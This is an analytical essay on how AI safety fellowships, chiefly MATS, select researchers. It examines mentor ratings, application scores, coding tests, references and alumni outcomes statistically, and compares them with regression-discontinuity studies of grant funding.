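Alignment's closest equivalent to these studies comes from MATS's records. Mentors rate each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the ratings that captures the most of their variation. This sum would capture 25% of the variation if the four ratings were unrelated and 100% if they were identical. In four cohorts of 76 to 106 fellows each, it captured 60 to 69%, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6 between pairs of ratings.

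MATS interprets this as a halo effect, in which a mentor's overall impression of a fellow influences every rating. But the same numbers could have other causes. People who are good at one part of research may tend to be good at the others, and fellows who care most about the mission may also read more and work harder. Some mentors may also give high marks for everything. Most mentors have only a few fellows, so it is hard to tell from the data whether a mentor rates generously or has an excellent group.

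A second mentor's ratings would help tell these apart. If one mentor's rating of a fellow's execution predicts another mentor's rating of the same fellow's knowledge, the overlap does not come only from one mentor's impression. MATS has more than one evaluation for some fellows, but averaged them for this analysis.

A second component accounted for another 21 to 23% of the variation in every cohort, so the ratings aren't entirely one-dimensional either. That share is higher than the 10 to 15% given in MATS's summary. The component might separate technical skill from commitment, but MATS doesn't report what it consists of and warns against reading much into samples of this size.

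Mentors' ratings also correlate only weakly with the scores that reviewers give the same fellows' research plans. The correlations were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three cohorts of 72 to 98 fellows each, and with so few fellows, the apparent decline could easily be chance. The pooled correlation is about 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 0.25.

MATS offers several explanations for the correlation of 0.13 between plan scores and mentor ratings, including noise and the possibility that reviewers and mentors value different things. Noise alone would explain it only if the two measures had an average reliability of about 0.13, lower than that of a single grant review. At the top of the confidence interval, the required reliability rises to 0.25, which is quite believable. If the plan scores have a reliability of 0.3 and the mentor ratings 0.5, the underlying correlation would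 be about 0.33, which would mean that reviewers and mentors judge related but mostly different qualities.

The most recent scoring rubric was the most ambitious, and MATS suggests that it may measure something like how far a plan would reduce risks from AI. A fellow could do excellent experiments for a mentor on a question that a reviewer considers unimportant. The mentor's high rating and the reviewer's low score would then both be right, and MATS would have to decide which one its admissions process should predict. It currently considers mentor ratings the cleaner measure.

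### Predicting the winners of a contest

Several judges assessed the same work in the Alignment Awards, a contest for new ideas on two open problems. One problem was how to build an AI system that lets people shut it down. The other was goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs elsewhere. The contest received 63 distinct entries on shutdown and 52 on goal misgeneralization.

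In a contest on two alignment problems, three junior researchers scored every entry for understanding of the problem, progress on it, and recognition of the entry's limits, with progress counting double. The 15 best entries went to Nate Soares, John Wentworth and Richard Ngo, who hold quite different views, and two of them read each one. One judge later recalled that the winning entry on the shutdown problem was far better than anything else submitted, and that the other problem had no clear winner. Judges with different views may therefore agree about outstanding work even if they can't agree on how to rank the rest.

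In 2023 a researcher tested whether GPT-4 could pick the same winners from the entries' 500-word summaries, hoping to use it to find new alignment researchers. The best prompt for scoring entries one at a time had been heavily adjusted on the goal misgeneralization contest. It found that contest's winner in 7 of 10 runs, but it never found the shutdown winner in 10 runs. A knockout tournament, in which GPT-4 compared two summaries at a time, found the shutdown winner in 5 of 10 runs and put it in the semifinals in 3 more, but never found the goal misgeneralization winner.

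Five hits in 10 is far better than the 1 in 63 expected by chance. But the experiment had only two cases, one winner per contest, and the runs repeat the same comparison. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, so its failures are weak evidence of what they could do.

Before settling on the contest, the researcher looked for a measure of later success to predict but found none suitable, a problem that a better model wouldn't solve. Alignment papers had too few citations, the first few paragraphs of a forum post were enough to predict its upvotes, and information on people's jobs was hard to collect.

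### Iterators and connectors

MATS staff describe three types of researcher. Iterators are strong at running experiments and improving on existing research agendas. Connectors develop new agendas, often by linking theory to something testable. Amplifiers make other researchers more productive, for instance by managing them. In late 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, and Ryan Kidd, a MATS director, argued publicly about whether MATS selects the right people.

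Kidd argued that MATS fellows had steadily become stronger. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Scores on a coding test, mentor ratings and job placements all improved. Kidd was confident that MATS was getting better at finding and training people, mostly iterators. Strong connectors seemed to make up a smaller share of each cohort, but Kidd thought their number had generally grown with the programme.

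Habryka replied that a falling acceptance rate was part of the problem, because a fellowship that becomes a prestigious route to well-paid jobs attracts more people who want those jobs and learn to look like good candidates. Mentor ratings might be rising because more mentors now wanted machine learning skill, and MATS had become good at supplying it. Large organisations also have the most money for hiring, so a fellowship that serves them will tend to produce people who carry out other people's plans. Habryka worried most about fellows who didn't seem to care about existential risk from AI, and claimed that by the end of the programme half of them couldn't really explain why AI might pose one.

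Kidd thought that claim was wrong, but largely agreed that more and more mentors cared mainly about execution, and thought this was good. Many of the technical mentors Habryka respected also looked for research ability, and believed people could learn strategy and taste on the job. Habryka agreed that people often can, but answered that researchers who do good work don't necessarily know what matters most for the field.

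Some people in the field argued that senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can carry out, so the field needs people who can execute. Others replied that hardly any of those ideas looked likely to solve the central problem. One mentor who wanted deeper work pointed out that visible results help fellows' careers most, whatever the mentor wants. That mentor had begun choosing people who would be happy to spend three months just thinking.

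Habryka makes a strong point that average ratings can rise when the mix of mentors changes, even if fellows haven't improved by any fixed standard. Comparing ratings from the same mentors over time would help, though those mentors' standards might also change. But even if the ratings are misleading, fellows may not have become worse, and Habryka offered no measurement showing that they have. Kidd's evidence supports the claim that MATS finds better iterators, and Habryka hardly disputed this.

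Both could be right about different parts of the distribution. One commenter suggested that early fellows, who had sought out an obscure field, were weaker on average but varied more. Suppose early fellows' ability had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3, while later fellows' had a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1. People above 3 would then be about three times as common in the early group, despite its lower average. Someone who attended both an early cohort and a later one also remembered more impressive people and more very weak ones in the earlier cohort. If a few exceptional people do most of the good, a programme could become less valuable even if every average it tracks improves.

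Kidd expected demand for connectors to recover as AI takes over more of the iterators' work. That seems plausible for coding and running experiments. But Jaffe and Sherburn found that a model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts, which suggests that AI may also take over some of what people call taste.

### How a criterion entrenches itself

A programme's early choice between iterators and connectors could become hard to reverse. People who do well by the first criterion become mentors, referees and advisers who choose people like themselves, and applicants learn what gets people in. When the programme later checks its admissions scores against mentors' ratings, the scores look more valid because the mentors were selected by the same standard. Judges will also agree more, but neither change shows that the criterion was right.

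Whether this happens depends on how judges combine their opinions. Suppose a field has two schools, A and B, with equal numbers of equally good applicants. Every judge adds 1.5 standard deviations to the scores of applicants from their own school, and 60% of the judges belong to A. If the programme averages the scores, A's applicants gain 0.9 standard deviations and B's gain 0.6. That lead of 0.3 gives A 65% of the places when the programme admits the top 5%. If those fellows become the next judges, and the same happens with each later cohort, A's share rises to 72%, 81% and 88% over the next three cohorts.

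A small lead matters more when the acceptance rate is lower. At a 5% acceptance rate, school A's majority grows whenever judges favor their own school by more than about one standard deviation, while at 50% the preference must exceed about 2.5 standard deviations. Below these thresholds, the schools drift back towards equal shares.

The result is different if each judge fills a separate place. Suppose 60% of judges belong to school A, and all judges choose from their own school four times out of five. School A then gets 56% of the fellows in the first cohort and 54% in the next. Even quite biased judges preserve variety, as long as people from both schools keep applying.

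MATS combines the two systems. Mentors rank their own applicants, but MATS chooses the mentors by averaging advisers' ratings. For winter 2024–25, it had 87 would-be mentors and 12 advisers, six of whom worked on interpretability and one on agent foundations. MATS generally accepted mentors with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10, so in this model one school could take over at the mentor stage. The risk has probably grown, since the share of would-be mentors accepted fell from 44% that winter to 27% for the following one. In the model, that drop lowers the bias needed for a majority to grow, from about 2.2 standard deviations to 1.6.

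MATS took precautions against this. It chose some mentors rated between 5 and 7 to broaden the range of research, partly to offset its advisers' biases, and gave extra weight to specialists' opinions in neglected areas. The results don't show advisers simply favoring their own subject. Half the advisers worked on interpretability, but MATS accepted 29% of the interpretability researchers who applied to be mentors and 40% of those who worked on the theory of agents and cooperation, which was close to the overall rate. One participant estimated that interpretability had made up between a third and a half of projects in an earlier cohort, so a dominant topic can become less favored.

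But those figures compare topics, and judges could share a preference that applies across topics. By one count, an early cohort had six mentors working on the basic principles of agency, while a much larger programme in late 2025 had two. A shared preference could explain the drop, but fewer good theorists may have applied, or the field may have learned that experiments are more useful. Most of the people best placed to judge between these explanations were themselves selected by this process.

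Disagreement among judges has some value. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. They argue that if judges are going to make mistakes, it is better for the mistakes to vary, so that the same kind of work isn't rejected every time. An applicant whom one mentor misjudges can apply to another, but this helps only if the second mentor looks for something different.

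## What one alignment fellowship's records show

MATS keeps records of who applied, which applicants its mentors wanted, and how mentors later rated the fellows, so it can test its selection of alignment researchers directly instead of relying on evidence from economics departments or grant panels. A set of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026 does this for cohorts 6 to 10, the last being the summer 2026 cohort.

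The analyses are unsigned and appear on a website separate from MATS's own. They are probably genuine, since they use application forms and mentor ratings that only MATS would have, and the 126 offers they count for summer 2026 are consistent with the 120 fellows MATS announced on its site. Their technical notes mention an instruction file for Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI model probably did much of the work. In several places the text contradicts the table beside it, and the tables are more reliable than the conclusions.

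MATS's pages, including those on later rounds such as *Autumn 2026*, list the same kinds of assessment but don't report how well any of them worked. In May, MATS had only just chosen its summer 2026 fellows, so all the evidence on performance during the fellowship comes from earlier cohorts.

### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

In earlier cohorts, each stream reviewed its own applicants, although MATS added some central review for cohort 9. For summer 2026, MATS centralised the first two stages and left only the third to the streams. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the counts.

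| Stage | Applicants left | Share of those left at the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | |
| Passed the first screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the streams | 804 | 40% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 24% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 67% |

The first screen removed few applicants. Most rejections came at the second stage, where MATS scored applications against its rubrics. The empirical track, which drew 1,683 of the applicants, scored applications from 0 to 4. Research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%.

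Technical execution is 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. MATS also multiplies the research skills mark by 1 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to their chosen streams, by 0.85 if it is adjacent, and by 0.60 if it is distant. An applicant with a 3 for everything scores 3.0 if their research is directly relevant and 2.4 if it is distant. The average among applicants who reached the streams was 2.46, so the multiplier alone can move a good physicist from well above average to just below it.

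MATS chose its composite weights by judgment, and the choice matters little. Among the 480 applicants in MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?*, the chosen weights predicted whether any stream ranked an applicant with an AUC of 0.674, compared with 0.675 for equal weights. Weights fitted to the data raised the AUC to 0.71, but they were tested on the same applicants used to fit them, so some of that gain comes from overfitting. This agrees with the finding from Kuncel and colleagues' field that a sensible weighted sum works about as well as an exact one.

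### Why an AUC of 0.82 is less than it seems

The score's AUC for predicting whether an applicant was ranked was 0.82 among all 1,683 empirical applicants and 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.72) among the 791 who applied to particular streams. MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* rightly treats the lower figure as less misleading.

The larger pool contains 892 applicants who never reached a stream, mostly because their scores were too low. They make up 58% of unranked applicants. No stream could rank them, so a low score for any of them counts as a correct prediction, whether or not a mentor would have liked them. The two published figures imply that the score separated ranked applicants from these 892 with an AUC of about 0.93, but from the unranked applicants whom streams did consider with an AUC of only 0.68.

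The score's AUC of 0.82 for the whole applicant pool is almost no evidence that the score works, because random numbers would have done nearly as well. Suppose MATS had given every applicant a random number, let the 791 highest through, and had streams choose 147 of them without regard to the number. On average, the chosen applicants would have outscored the others among the 791 half the time, and applicants below the cutoff every time. Averaged over the whole pool, that gives an AUC of 0.79.

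The 0.68 is real but limited evidence. Range restriction lowers it, and if mentors saw the scores before ranking, that raised it. It also measures only whom mentors wanted, not who does good research, and MATS's coding test seemed to show that the two can differ widely.

### The coding test

MATS gave applicants to cohorts 7 through 9 the same commercial coding test, from CodeSignal. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the test results with admission decisions and with mentors' ratings of the people admitted. The confidence intervals are approximate and based on the sample sizes.

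| Cohort | Applicants tested | AUC for admission | Fellows with ratings | Correlation with mentor rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 499 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 | −0.36 to 0.16 |
| 8 | 894 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 | −0.40 to 0.05 |
| 9 | 924 | 0.78 | 71 | 0.02 | −0.21 to 0.25 |

If MATS had been using the test correctly, it should expect a correlation near zero between fellows' test scores and how well they do. MATS instead calls it a paradox that the test predicts who gets in but not who does well, and the overview recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

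Suppose selectors combine coding scores optimally with everything else they know, and their overall judgment has a validity of 0.5. Suppose coding scores also correlate at 0.4 with that judgment, which is about what an AUC of 0.7 for admission implies. The coding test then has a validity of 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.20, among all applicants. Among the top 10% on overall judgment, its correlation with performance falls to 0.04, because the weak coders in that group have other strengths. A clearly positive correlation among fellows would mean that selectors had given the test too little weight, and a clearly negative correlation would mean that they had given it too much.

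Across the three cohorts, the correlation is about −0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.05. So selectors may have given coding somewhat too much weight, and the data are only barely consistent with their having weighted it correctly. On the same assumptions, −0.09 among fellows corresponds to a validity of about 0.1 among applicants, with an interval from roughly 0 to 0.2. MATS wouldn't lose much by dropping a test that weak, and applicants would save some hours. The case for dropping it rests on that saved time, because the records don't show that coding skill is irrelevant to how fellows perform.

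The ratings for separate qualities also seem to reflect a selection process in which strength in one area could make up for weakness in another. Coding scores correlated with mentors' ratings of commitment to the mission at −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14, or about −0.25 overall, which is too large to put down to chance. The correlations with research execution were only −0.09, −0.08 and −0.04. MATS describes the pattern as inconsistent, but the correlation with commitment is negative every time. An applicant with little record in AI safety probably needed an excellent coding score to get in, while one with a long record could get in with a lower score. Strong programmers in general may also care less about AI risk. MATS could test this by comparing coding scores with motivation scores among all its applicants, including those it rejected.

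Some of the test's apparent power to predict admission came from MATS giving a zero to anyone it caught cheating, since those people presumably had little chance of admission. In summer 2026, MATS used a different version of the test, which predicted who would be ranked with an AUC of 0.61 among people who had reached the streams. Adding the test score to the application score raised the AUC only from 0.68 to 0.69, according to MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*.

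Despite the advice to drop coding tests, MATS still included them among the possible assessments for autumn 2026 and kept one for winter 2027. The old correlations may not apply to these newer tests.

### What the whole application predicts

MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines all the application data it can use. For cohort 7, this was the coding score, level of education, and three counts of skills: those the applicant seemed to be familiar with, to have applied, and to be expert in. For cohorts 8 and 9, it adds central-review scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. It reports results as R², the share of the variation in mentors' ratings that a weighted sum of these measures can account for.

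The text says that application features explain less than 25% of the variation in every cohort. The table gives 8%, 34% and 26%. The raw figures are too high, however, because regression picks whichever weights fit these particular fellows best, and so fits some of their luck as well. If all the predictors were useless, the expected R² would still be the number of predictors divided by one less than the number of people. With nine predictors and 67 people, that is 9/66, or 0.14. The usual adjustment removes this effect:

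adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) / (n − k − 1)

- n is the number of fellows.
- k is the number of predictors.

| Cohort | Fellows | Predictors | Reported R² | R² expected from useless predictors | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| 8 | 67 | 9 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 55 | 9 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

An adjusted value below zero means the predictors did slightly worse than random numbers would on average. The claim of less than 25% is true after adjustment. Only the result for cohort 8 is clearly better than chance. A result like cohort 9's would come up about one time in ten if nothing in the application mattered. The sample sizes are somewhat uncertain, because the summary in MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* gives 37 and 58 fellows for the first two cohorts.

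MATS concludes that selection from applications is fundamentally noisy, which may be too pessimistic about cohort 8. An adjusted R² of 0.23 is a correlation of 0.48, even among people who had already passed a severe selection. If mentors' ratings have a reliability of 0.5, which would be typical for supervisors, no predictor could explain more than half of their variation, so applications would have explained nearly half of the variation that could be predicted. However, most mentors had chosen these fellows after reading the same applications, and a mentor who was impressed by someone's record in March may still be impressed in August, regardless of how the fellow performed in between.

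The adjusted figures also depend on knowing the best weights. A formula with weights fitted to 67 fellows would do worse on the next cohort. A standard estimate of this loss implies that the formula from cohort 8 would account for about 10% of the variation in new fellows' ratings, and that the formula from cohort 9 would account for none. With so few fellows, MATS is better off setting weights by judgment, as it does now.

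The most consistent result is that human reviewers' scores had a higher R² than a language model's counts of the skills in an application. MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* analyzes the two separately. The four human scores had an R² of 0.16 in cohort 8 and 0.18 in cohort 9, or 0.12 in both after adjustment. The model's counts had an R² of 0.05 and 0.06, or 0.01 after adjustment.

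| Source of the predictors | Adjusted R², cohort 8 (86 fellows) | Adjusted R², cohort 9 (59 fellows) |
|---|---|---|
| Four scores from human reviewers | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Three counts of skills from a language model | 0.01 | 0.01 |

An adjusted R² of 0.12 is a correlation of 0.35, and finding it twice makes luck a less likely explanation. When MATS automated the review for summer 2026, it replaced a method that had some evidence behind it with one that had not yet been compared with any fellow's performance. That doesn't mean the change was a mistake, because nobody had run the 2026 version of the rubric, which produces full scores for research, engineering and soft skills, on the earlier applications.

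### A test that MATS didn't design

MATS also compared its application scores with a measure other than mentors' ratings. A joint stream run by Anthropic and OpenAI sent some of its summer 2026 applicants a five-hour research engineering task that it had designed without reference to MATS's rubric. Among the 87 people who finished the task, the correlation between their results and their application scores was 0.05. MATS considered this comparison its cleanest external check.

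The confidence interval runs from −0.17 to 0.26, so a modest correlation among these 87 people is possible. The correlation among all applicants could be much higher. MATS doesn't report how much the 87 people's scores varied compared with all applicants' scores, but if they varied half as much, the standard correction would turn 0.26 into 0.48. The result is therefore consistent with the score being either useless or good.

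Some components predicted performance worse than chance. For an above-average result on the task, the mathematics mark had an AUC of 0.34 and soft skills had an AUC of 0.39, with both confidence intervals below 0.5. The mathematics result is probably due to the stream inviting some people for their engineering and others for their mathematics, then setting them all an engineering task, rather than to mathematics making people worse at engineering.

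The joint stream turned away 80 of the 87 after the task. Those 80 averaged 22 on it, compared with 32 for the six who received offers. Other streams ranked 29% of the 80, so others in the field still wanted some of the applicants who failed this task.

### Publications

MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 over four cohorts for predicting which fellows went on to publish. MATS calls this a moderate signal and cites it as a reason to keep asking about applicants' publication records. It warns that the figures are optimistic because the model was tested on the same fellows used to fit it.

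These results show no sign that applications predict publications. The four cohorts contained 42, 26, 21 and 87 people, and only 10 to 26 in each had published. The analysis used five predictors in each of the first two cohorts and nine in each of the others. With samples this small, even useless predictors would be expected to produce AUCs of about 0.71, 0.78, 0.91 and 0.75. The reported AUCs were 0.72, 0.76, 0.78 and 0.75.

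Past publications may well predict later ones, as they do for other scientists, but there is too little data here to show it. Fellows in cohort 9 had only about six months to publish anything, so the model for that cohort partly predicts who published quickly.

### References

The hiring managers MATS interviewed trusted references more than almost anything else. MATS tested a much cruder version of that idea, because its analyses cover the referee's type of organisation but not what the referee wrote.

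In summer 2026, streams ranked 20% of applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7% of those who did not, according to MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. Much of this gap reflected which applicants reached the streams. Among empirical-track applicants who did, having such a referee predicted ranking with an AUC of 0.57, where 0.5 is chance.

The evidence on later performance comes from one cohort. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers 86 fellows from cohort 9, of whom 32 had a referee from an AI safety organisation. Mentors rated those 32 an average of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the other 54, a difference of only about 1.3 times its standard error. Once MATS took the four human review scores into account, knowing whether a fellow had such a referee did not improve the prediction.

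Fellows with a referee from academic machine learning scored 0.49 points lower than the rest. The gap is about twice its standard error, but one gap of that size is not surprising in a table with seven kinds of referee. Selection could also have produced it, because academic referees are common among strong machine learning students with little background in safety, and two of the four qualities that mentors rate are knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission.

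Hiring managers value a referee whose judgment they know and who has seen the candidate work. A label such as "AI safety org" doesn't show whether a referee meets either condition, so these results don't count against the managers' view. MATS could run a far better test than any of these by comparing referees' answers on its form with fellows' later ratings, much as Bai and colleagues did for economists.

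### The same ratings under different rules

MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* finds that mentors' ratings of fellows stayed remarkably stable as MATS changed its selection methods and its applicant pool grew. If better selection produced better fellows, one might expect those ratings to have risen.

| Cohort | Fellows rated | Average rating out of 10 | Share rated 8 or higher |
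|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| 7 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| 8 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| 9 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

The ratings in the table are not quite "stable". The text gives the share of high ratings as 25 to 35%, but two of the four cohorts fall outside that range. Cohort 9, the first with some central review, was rated 0.3 points higher than the three before it, a little over twice the standard error. MATS may be right not to make much of this difference, since the form and the mentors both changed.

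Even a truly flat line would be weak evidence that selection hadn't improved. Suppose MATS had gone from admitting the top 10% of applicants to admitting the top 5%, using a selection process with a validity of 0.4. The average fellow would improve by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.13 points on this scale. The standard error of the difference between two cohorts of this size is about 0.16 points, so the improvement would be too small to detect, even if every mentor had applied the same standard throughout.

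Mentors almost certainly didn't apply the same standard every year. A mentor who has supervised ten fellows judges the eleventh against them, and a fellow rated 7 in a strong year may be better than one rated 8 in a weak year. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* reports that acceptance rates fell steeply from 2022 to 2025, so standards may have risen along with the fellows. The table is compatible with Kidd's claim that fellows have improved and with Habryka's that the ratings reflect a change of mentors. It is also compatible with MATS's preferred explanation, that the quality of the applicant pool sets a ceiling no change in procedure can lift, but the ratings don't support that explanation over the other two.

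### People whom the score would have missed

MATS's overview recommends automatically rejecting anyone whose application score falls below about the 30th or 40th percentile of the people who now reach the streams. It argues that the streams almost never rank such people, so reading their applications wastes mentors' time.

In MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*, 33 of the 130 people whom streams ranked came from the lowest four tenths by composite percentile, so a floor at the 40th percentile would have removed a quarter of the applicants whom mentors wanted. Streams ranked 19% of the people in the lowest tenth and 30% of those in the third, but only 2% of those in the fourth.

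Jumps that large between neighbouring tenths are unlikely to be chance, and probably arose because some low scorers had come in by another route. MATS let in 133 people because a language model had matched them with particular streams, and 14 more because their coding scores were in the top tenth. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that streams ranked 5 of those 14, and none of the 14 lowest scorers who had come in by the normal route. That comparison favours the strong coders, whose average score was 2.55, compared with 0.06 for the other group. A better comparison is with everyone who reached the streams, of whom 19% were ranked. At that rate, five or more out of 14 would be ranked by chance about one time in ten.

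One stream runs its own selection process, and 23 of the people who had trained in it also went through the central one. The central process passed nine of them and failed 14. Streams later ranked five of the nine and eight of the 14, which is nearly the same proportion. The central verdict apparently made no difference for people who had already shown what they could do on real research. The numbers are tiny, and the stream that trained these people may be the one that ranked most of them. But this is almost the only place in the records with a second opinion on people whom the central score rejected, and the streams disagreed with the rejection more often than not.

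At the other end, the score does little to distinguish among strong applicants. Streams ranked 35% of the people in the second-highest tenth and 38% of those in the highest, a gap far smaller than its margin of error. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* checks whether streams that ranked at least five people put them in the same order as the score. The correlations range from −0.60 to 0.88 across 25 streams and average about 0.15. With so few people per stream, chance alone would produce almost exactly this much spread, though MATS suggests asking the streams with negative correlations what they look for.

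The records do support using the score for a rough cut of the lowest-scoring applicants, which would be useful because it would spare mentors half the reading. Among empirical applicants, streams ranked 29% of those in the top fifth by score and 8% of those in the next fifth. The cutoff inflates that contrast, but the lowest scorers still seem likely to include fewer people whom mentors would want.

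The number of strong applicants a cutoff would reject depends on the score's validity for research ability among everyone who applied, which nobody knows. If MATS had passed the top 47% of its empirical applicants on the score, the share that reached the streams, it would have rejected about 12 of the 84 applicants in the true top 5% at a validity of 0.5, or about 24 at a validity of 0.3. To find out which is closer, MATS would need to know what became of the 892 people it turned away at that stage, but its records on them end with the rejection.

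## Whether alumni success shows that selection worked

Fellowships usually cite what their alumni do now as evidence that the programs work. Most alumni do seem to stay in the field, but this would show that selection worked only if the fellowship chose people who would have succeeded anyway. It could instead have trained them well, or given them a recognized name for their CV and contacts who hire, which would help even those who learned nothing.

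### What the alumni figures count

In late 2025, MATS stated that 80% of the alumni who had finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded an active organisation in the area. It didn't say how many people that covered, how it had traced them, or what counted as safety work. The definition matters for people such as the two alumni at Anthropic who told MATS in 2024 that they worked on AI capabilities. They worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and someone counting by employer could easily have put them down as working on safety.

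In 2024, 72 people answered a MATS survey of alumni from its first four programmes, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in alignment and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. The response rate implies about 157 alumni in all, so about 85 didn't reply. The share of all alumni still in alignment would be 36% if none of those 85 were, and 90% if all of them were. People who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the true share is probably below 78%.

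In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni answered another survey, and MATS analysed the 106 it could match to cohorts with application data. Across these cohorts, 95% of respondents were listed at an AI safety organisation and 81% at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models), with some people possibly in both groups. These figures look too high. The frontier lab column probably contains an error, because it includes all 18 respondents from programme 8.1, which appears to be the extension phase that most of the summer 2025 fellows had only just begun. MATS also treats the survey as an upper bound, because successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond.

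The survey is more useful for what alumni thought had helped them:

| What alumni credited | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

MATS alumni mentioned skill more often than any other single benefit of the program. But the résumé, connections and references together got 75 mentions, more than twice as many as skill, and MATS concludes that connections and résumés dominate the answers. Alumni therefore believe that both training and prestige helped them. They can't say much about whether selection worked, because none of them knows from experience what would have happened if MATS had rejected them.

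Chris Clay built a larger dataset by hand from 647 profiles of participants in nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, 118 from GovAI and 84 from ERA. Clay's preliminary estimate, which relied on AI tools and quick personal judgments, was that about 80% were now working in AI safety. Clay called the estimate directional. The profiles include some current participants and cover only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, by Clay's estimate a third to a half of all alumni. The dataset has about half of MATS's alumni, who numbered 446 by January 2026 according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Someone who has gone back to ordinary software work may well have removed the fellowship from their profile.

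Other programmes publish less. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 people out of more than 200 fellows. Pivotal lists employers of its 129 alumni but gives no rate. It does warn that its high satisfaction scores are not the same as research impact.

Better response rates would improve all these figures, but none of them includes a single rejected applicant.

### Why rejected applicants matter

Here are three invented programmes. In each, 80% of fellows are working in the field two years later.

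| Programme | All fellows | Fellows just above the cut-off | Applicants just below it | All rejected applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses well, adds nothing | 80% | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Chooses no better than a lottery, helps a great deal | 80% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Does neither, but only very committed people apply | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Following up the rejected applicants would identify the third programme but wouldn't distinguish the first two, since both have a gap of 50 points between fellows and everyone else. Distinguishing them requires looking at applicants near the cut-off, an approach called a regression discontinuity design. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off are almost equally promising, so a sudden jump in outcomes there is the effect of getting in. A steady rise in outcomes with application score on either side of the cut-off is evidence that the score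 identifies better people.

The jump reflects the effects of both training and prestige. Researchers can partly separate the two by checking whether the jump appears in the quality of people's work or only in rewards such as jobs and grants.

### Grants just above and below the line

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, used this design to study a Dutch grant of €250,000 for recent PhD graduates. The funder ranked applicants by their review scores and awarded grants strictly in that order. Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

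| Later outcome | Narrow losers | Narrow winners |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the funder's mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won the mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had received more than twice as much in later grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000 excluding the first grant. Applicants in neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the competition didn't differ like this, so a difference in ability at the funding cutoff is an unlikely explanation.

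The gap is partly due to the losers applying less often. If they had applied as often as the winners, with their own success rate of 25% per applicant, about 15% of them would have won, which would have closed less than a third of the gap. The rest comes from the higher success rate of winners who applied (44%). Either the first grant impressed reviewers, or it gave winners time to write a better proposal.

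Winning the grant had no visible effect on applicants' research. Publications, citations and h-index didn't jump at the funding cut-off. Higher-ranked applicants had stronger records after the competition, but by about the same margin as before it. The committee's ranking therefore contained some information about who would do well, while the grant itself mostly changed who got more money and a professorship. A fellowship that counted later jobs and funding as proof of good selection would be counting the effects of its own decision.

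A similar study in the United States seemed to find that being turned down for a grant was good for people. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared junior scientists who applied between 1990 and 2005 for the NIH's main research grant, which was worth $1.3 million on average over five years. Of these, 561 had narrowly won and 623 had narrowly missed. Beforehand, the two groups were alike on all 11 characteristics the researchers measured, including earlier publications and citations.

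Over the next ten years, the near-miss scientists who stayed active published about as many papers as the winners, and their papers were more likely to be highly cited. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. But scientists counted as active only if they applied for or received another NIH grant, and a near miss raised the chance of disappearing from the NIH system by about 12.6 percentage points. If the weaker near-miss scientists gave up, those who remained would look better than the winners even if failure had taught them nothing.

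Wang and colleagues tested this objection by removing winners until the same share of each group remained. They removed those with the most papers and the fewest hits, which made the remaining winners look better. The losers still did better, but their advantage shrank, with the odds ratio for a hit paper falling from 1.25 to 1.17. They also found that, before the grant decision, the losers who stayed had not looked better than the winners who stayed. They concluded that failure itself had probably improved people.

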